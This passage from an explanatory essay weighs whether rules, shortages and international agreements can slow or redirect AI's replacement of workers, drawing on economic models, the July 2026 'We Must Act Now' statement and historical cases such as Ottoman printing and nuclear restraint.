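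The strongest reason to slow down is therefore political. An economy that can afford AI can probably afford to compensate the workers AI displaces, but only if a legislature is willing to pass new taxes. A rule against replacing workers costs the government almost nothing. Payments may also fail to make up for poor health or the loss of purpose. Levy Yeyati counts these harms as a separate loss from leaving work for good, but assumes the size of that loss.

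### The July 2026 statement

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now." Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Signers included OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to CNA's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*. Economists as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen also signed, and within two days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026).

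The statement warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, and might displace large numbers of workers. It asked economists, governments and technology leaders to study the economics of such powerful AI, and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it toward complementing people. It didn't call for a slowdown, a tax or any other particular policy, which helps explain why so many people who disagree with one another signed it.

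Cochrane objected that policymakers would be steering something they did not understand, and was glad that nobody had done that with the steam engine. On the podcast, Cochrane said that before proposing a rule, economists should identify a market failure, meaning private decisions that leave people worse off than they need to be. With US unemployment at 4.1%, Cochrane saw no damage yet and thought governments could respond if it appeared.

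Crowded retraining, workers who can't borrow and firms that ignore lost demand are all market failures that economists had described before July. The models show that these failures are possible, but not that they are large or that a real legislature would correct them without doing more harm. The evidence on both points is still thin.

Waiting for proof is also risky. In Levy Yeyati's model, retraining capacity helps most if it exists before job losses peak, because that is when most people give up. Defending the statement, Korinek similarly argued that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. If a country waits until unemployment has risen to start training teachers and opening colleges, they will probably be ready too late.

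The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign the "We Must Act Now" statement because it did not specify the actions to be taken (Smith, 2026, *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*). *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* proposes an alternative text that would drop the call to steer AI and have governments build the ability to respond quickly. Such a policy could include retraining and compensation without requiring anyone to predict which uses of AI will prove harmful.

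### How to use the extra years

Slowing a change is different from postponing it. In Levy Yeyati's model, people give up when too many lose their jobs at once. A five-year ban followed by automation at the original speed would drive just as many people out of work five years later. If firms then rushed to catch up, even more people would give up. A rule that eases gradually, for instance by reducing the required hours of human review each year, would spread the job losses out better than one that ends on a fixed date.

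Extra years help most if governments use them to expand retraining. Suppose 40% of the people in the queue in the town of 1,000 workers found new work each year instead of 20%. If automation were fast and 15% still gave up each year, about 95 people would leave work for good instead of 150. If automation were slow and 5% gave up, about 39 would leave instead of 70. Better retraining also makes a faster change safer, and in Levy Yeyati's model it raises the best speed of automation.

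Firms could reduce some of the demand on public programs by retraining their own staff for other jobs. Governments would also need to arrange income support or loans for people between jobs, and to run trials to find out which occupations AI can take over. Young people need that information most, since they can still choose a different career.

Few of the existing rules on AI do much of this. California's 60 days' notice gives workers too little time to train for most occupations, and China's October measures only encourage retraining.

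## Do these limits change only the date, or also the direction?

Shortages and rules can postpone the replacement of workers, but the outcome may be the same once they end. Barnett and colleagues expect that it will be. They have a commercial interest in the answer, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join their company, Mechanize. This is a reason to check their evidence carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

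### The argument for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Inventions appear soon after the discoveries they depend on.
2. Societies with similar problems end up with similar technologies, because few solutions work well.
3. No society can forgo for long a technology that brings large and quick economic or military advantages.
4. AI that replaces workers completely will bring such advantages.
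5. People will therefore build and use it, and barriers affect only the date.

They support the fourth step by comparing two ways of cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no people there. They accept that AI will mostly assist workers at first, while its abilities are limited, but they expect full replacements to outcompete tools that assist workers in the long run.

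### Do inventions arrive on schedule?

Several famous inventions had more than one inventor. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

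These examples include only inventions that somebody made promptly. A fair test would also count inventions that were possible long before anyone made them. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives some examples. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733. In England, investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

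The evidence that societies converge is also mixed. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish independently developed irrigation, street grids and professional armies. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Drago also thinks AI arrived early because of particular decisions. Google published the design of the Transformer when it could have kept it secret, and donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return.

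In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a position between the two, arguing that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually. If Clancy is right, Barnett and colleagues state the first two steps of the argument too strongly, but a weaker version would be enough for their conclusion. The dispute then depends on whether societies can decline a technology that works.

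### Technologies that governments tried to stop

The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power plants. Barnett and colleagues say this was easy because coal, gas and dams supply the same electricity at a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else is as powerful, and several countries built them despite international opposition.

But most countries that considered nuclear weapons did not get them. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts about 31 countries that at least explored a weapons program and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might soon have nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today.

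The record of limiting nuclear weapons offers workers only limited encouragement. Keeping the number of nuclear powers small makes war less dangerous, but keeping the number of AI developers small would not protect jobs, because one company can sell its models to employers everywhere. The limit on use is more relevant, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, as Fauchet (2026) notes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*. However, employers have less reason to comply with rules on AI, because breaking one usually risks a fine, whereas a country that used a nuclear weapon would risk its own destruction.

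Barnett and colleagues' other cases involve things that are easy to copy or smuggle. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for officials. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Britain tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial machines and skilled technicians at home. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 2012) finds that these controls became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

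Openly released AI models are as easy to copy as encryption software, but replacing millions of workers also takes large data centers. A rule that schools must have human teachers doesn't depend on keeping the technology secret. The encryption and machinery cases are therefore better evidence against limits on who may have AI than against limits on how a hospital or school may use it.

### Three centuries without a printing press

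Barnett and colleagues also cite the printing press, which Catholic monarchs censored without stopping Protestantism. The Ottoman Empire is a counterexample. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) reports that the scribes' guild in Paris delayed printing by only 20 years, whereas the Ottomans took almost three centuries, until 1729, to approve printing in Ottoman Turkish. The Ottomans adopted firearms quickly, so they were not hostile to technology in general.

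Coşgel and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which a ruler's revenue is the country's output multiplied by the share the ruler can collect. Suppose output is 100 and the ruler collects 20%. A new technology doubles output but weakens the religious authorities who persuade people to obey, so the ruler can collect only 8%. Revenue falls from 20 to 16, so the ruler is better off blocking the technology even though it would make the country richer. Guns made output more valuable to the ruler and strengthened the army, so the ruler had no such reason to block them.

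Modern governments could face a similar choice, because they raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages. A government that cannot tax AI profits may lose revenue as AI replaces workers, even if the economy grows.

A ban may not explain the Ottoman Empire's slow adoption of printing. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* notes that modern historians doubt there was ever a formal prohibition, since nobody can find the official documents. Opposition from scribes is another possible explanation. The empire published only 142 books between 1726 and 1838, while Western printers had produced some 30,000 different books by 1500.

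Printing did eventually arrive, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but the delay may have had effects that long outlasted it. In the 1860s, illiteracy in the formerly Ottoman part of what is now Romania was about 20 percentage points higher than in the formerly Habsburg part. The gap was still 7.5 points in 1948 and became negligible only by 2002. The researchers attribute the gap to the combination of late printing and low spending on schools.

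### Is AI harder to restrain?

Governments have abandoned many other technologies that seemed promising. The Verfassungsblog essay lists radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up, and weather-control programs, which ended because of treaties. It argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because they forget the dangerous weapons that nobody built.

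Some of these projects would probably have failed anyway, and the essay acknowledges that AI lacks several features that made them easier to restrain. Several competing AI companies earn money from each new model, while many of the abandoned projects needed years of work before they could earn anything, and a single institution often controlled them.

Public aversion also helped to stop some technologies. In 2022 the essay described aversion to AI as weak or absent, but that has changed. In a June 2026 Pew survey that Fauchet cites, 71% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30 the figure was 73%, up from 61% two years earlier. Voters have also begun to restrict data centers, though mostly because of the centers' local effects.

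### Can any evidence refute "eventually"?

No one can disprove a prediction without a date, because the event may still happen. Barnett and colleagues come close to making such a prediction when they discuss human cloning, which they acknowledge looks like a counterexample. They reply that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage.

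A calculation shows when this reply is reasonable. Suppose people's resistance to cloning, if it is temporary, has a 50% chance of breaking down every 50 years. There would then be a 66% chance of seeing no cloning for 30 years. Someone who began 90% sure that cloning was inevitable, and gave a 10% chance to the resistance lasting forever, should still be 86% sure after 30 years without cloning.

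If a technology pays off so quickly that resistance has a 50% chance of breaking down in each five-year period, the chance of 30 years of restraint is under 2%, and observing such restraint should lower the same person's confidence from 90% to 12%. The absence of cloned people is therefore weak evidence about AI, but evidence could count against the claim that full automation is inevitable if its supporters said how quickly they expect resistance to fail.

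They would also have to state in advance which technologies count. Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues can dismiss any technology that people declined by saying its advantages were not decisive after all. *No True Scotland*, by criticalmaas, describes a related habit of discounting societies that took a different path as not "true" technological civilizations.

One could test the claim that these limits change only the date by predicting that, within 15 years of AI becoming cheaper than people for a job, employers in every large economy will have given AI most of that work. A large country that kept people doing most of the work for longer, without becoming much poorer than its rivals, would be evidence against the claim.

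Believing that a technology is inevitable can also affect whether it arrives. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often presented AI's development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen." Fisher (2025) argues in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first.

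Predictions can also make the predicted outcome less likely. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022), fear that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons led governments to adopt policies that helped prevent this.

### Could developers build a different kind of AI first?

Renewable energy is Drago's main example of choosing which technology to develop first. Governments subsidized wind and solar power when they were too expensive to compete, and larger-scale production made them cheaper. Drago wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that assists people, before AI that replaces them takes over the market.

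Drago thinks this is somewhat urgent because ordinary people can pay for such tools only while they still earn wages. Individual customers also outnumber large employers and adopt products faster, so developers serving them could learn and improve more quickly.

The comparison with solar power is weak because solar panels succeeded by becoming cheaper than fossil fuels while giving customers the same electricity. The cost of using a tool that assists a worker always includes the worker's pay, which doesn't fall as production grows. In the earlier example of the analyst's report, producing it with AI cost $40, of which $25 was for the analyst's time. If AI became reliable enough to work unchecked without raising other costs, the report would cost $15. A tool that kept the analyst involved could then compete only if the analyst made the report worth at least $25 more, or if somebody paid a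 permanent subsidy.

In some work people may well add that much, because they know things about their customers and colleagues that no model has learned. Drago also proposes building highly capable AI for narrow fields such as biology, which could bring many of the benefits without replacing workers in general. But others would still have an incentive to build general systems.

Under Drago's most durable proposal, people would own AI systems trained on their own knowledge, which would work and trade for them. They could then earn an income even if AI did all the work. This would change who benefits from automation without preventing it. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is developing such systems, so both sides of this debate have a commercial interest in what they recommend.

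### Competition between countries

Barnett and colleagues expect any country that rejects advanced AI to fall far behind. Some historical evidence suggests that rivalry speeds up adoption. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied 20 major technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among more countries. They think leaders who feel threatened from abroad are more willing to overrule industries and workers that oppose a new technology.

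When leaders feel secure, domestic opposition to a technology can be very effective. Milner and Solstad cite earlier research that attributes half of the observed variation in the spread of technology to lobbying. The Ottomans adopted guns quickly and printing slowly, which fits this pattern. Competition may therefore force countries to use AI in weapons and export industries long before it forces them to use it in schools.

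How much a country would lose by holding back on AI depends on how much AI raises growth. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes and AI raises growth in one of them from 2% to 3% a year. After 20 years, the country that stayed at 2% would be 18% poorer than the other, a gap that many prosperous countries already have with the United States. If AI raised growth to 10%, the gap would be 78%, which few governments could defend to voters or the military.

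The loss also depends on which work a country protects:

| Work | Could AI abroad take it over? | Who pays for a rule that protects it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software, bookkeeping, customer service | Yes, over the internet | Employers, until customers switch to foreign suppliers |
| Office work in exporting firms | Yes, indirectly, as foreign competitors cut their prices | The exporters and their workers |
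| Licensed medical and legal work | Often, but the law can refuse to recognize it | Patients and clients |
| Nursing, teaching, construction | Only with machines or software used on site | Residents, through prices and taxes |

Suppose an exporter's product costs $100 to make, including $40 of office work that AI could do for $4. A foreign competitor that uses AI can make the same product for $64. If the exporter's own country forbids it to do the same, it will lose sales or have to cut wages. The country's currency would tend to fall until some of its exports were competitive again, but its people would be poorer. The country could tax imports made with AI, though customs officers would struggle to tell whether a foreign factory had used AI for its bookkeeping.

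A rule that schools must employ human teachers would put the exporter at a much smaller disadvantage. It would raise taxes, and the exporter's staff might have learned less at school if AI taught better than people, but foreign schools could not take the schools' pupils.

China shows that a country can compete in AI and still protect some workers. Its court rulings for dismissed workers are compatible with the government's promotion of AI, because severance pay doesn't stop a firm from using the technology. The need to compete with China is therefore a much weaker argument against severance pay than against a ban on AI in export industries. But for the same reason, China's dismissal rules probably have more effect on when workers lose their jobs and how much they receive than on whether AI eventually replaces them.

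### Could countries agree to hold back?

Countries would have less to lose from restraint under an international agreement, because none would fall behind by observing it. Fauchet argues that whoever ignores voluntary limits gains an advantage, and that American rules would be largely symbolic if China and Europe did not adopt similar ones. Fauchet supports the limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, but wants a global agreement with a way to verify compliance. Governments would have to decide how to measure the limits and who would monitor them, and would probably have to revise them every year or two.

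Limits on building AI would be easier to monitor than limits on its use. Few companies make advanced chips, and the largest data centers are hard to hide. An agreement to keep people in office jobs would require inspectors to check millions of employers. But the OpenAI proposal would restrain developers only until they reached the safety milestone it sets. Even if every country joined, such an agreement would postpone the crossover but would not be designed to prevent it.

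### How a delay could change the outcome

In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller agrees with Barnett and colleagues that technology largely shapes society, but thinks the route still matters. Britain was probably going to lose most of its empire. Yet Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people, killed hundreds of thousands and left border disputes that continue today. Similarly, two countries could both automate most work but differ greatly in who owns the machines and how people without jobs live.

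A delay could also affect the direction, because workers have more power while employers need them. A strike is costly to a firm that cannot replace its staff, but it can encourage a firm to automate if AI can do the work. Workers may therefore be able to win a share in the ownership of AI, or taxes on its profits, before AI can replace them but not afterwards. A government could also use the delay to buy shares gradually. If it bought 1% of the leading AI companies each year for ten years, the public would own a tenth of them by the end.

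Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, favors automation, but in an earlier article that Drago quotes, he put the chance that wages fall below the level needed to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People would then need income from other sources. Mechanize argues that they would get it, because rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income even though the wealthy would prefer otherwise. Drago and keller are less confident. They point to governments that live on oil revenue, many of which treat their citizens badly because they don't depend on their citizens' work.

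In *Betting on Humans*, Leicht and Ball also argue that present policy will help determine what happens to human labor. A delay gives voters and unions time to make some human roles permanent, for example by requiring a human judge or teacher. Employers may resist such a rule less before AI can do the job, while the rule costs them nothing. If the rule survives, AI can become cheaper than people without replacing them. A similar rule has kept New Jersey's gas station attendants employed for decades after self-service became cheaper.

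Customers may also keep choosing human service even if no law requires it. If AI made most other things cheap, people could spend more of their income on live performance, personal care or a teacher they know. A delay could strengthen these preferences, or it could just postpone people getting used to automated service. Passengers were once afraid of elevators without operators, but most got used to them.

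### When a delay changes nothing

Extra years help only if someone settles these questions and the rules last. Falling AI prices threaten a rule less than they seem to, because the rule can't cost customers more than a person charges for the task. If a person charges $100 and AI could do the task for $50, the rule costs customers $50. If the price of AI halves three more times, to about $6, the rule costs them about $94. The pressure to drop the rule keeps growing only if AI also becomes better than people, or if cheap AI would let customers buy much more than they can now, such as a private tutor for every child.

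Exemptions may be more dangerous because each one is small. Utah already lets AI renew some prescriptions, and a successful trial would be a good argument for allowing it to do more. If lawmakers exempted a tenth of the remaining protected work every year, less than half of that work would still be protected after seven years, even though nobody had voted to repeal the rule.

Limits on AI would change only the date, for a given kind of work, if all of the following were true:

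- AI eventually does the whole job at least as well as a person, and customers don't value the person's presence.
- Employers or countries that adopt it gain a large advantage quickly.
- Customers can buy the work from somewhere without the rule, or the rule becomes so expensive that voters repeal it.
- No international agreement prevents the most permissive countries from undercutting the rest.
- The laws, contracts and ownership arrangements that people make during the delay do not outlast it.

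Bookkeeping could well meet the first four conditions, so the main choice there is who receives the savings. Primary school teaching probably fails the first and the third, at least for many years.

Shortages are more likely than rules to change only the date. When chips or electricity are scarce, high prices reward anyone who can supply more, which tends to end the shortage. A rule that protects jobs, however, gives the people who benefit from it a reason to oppose its repeal.
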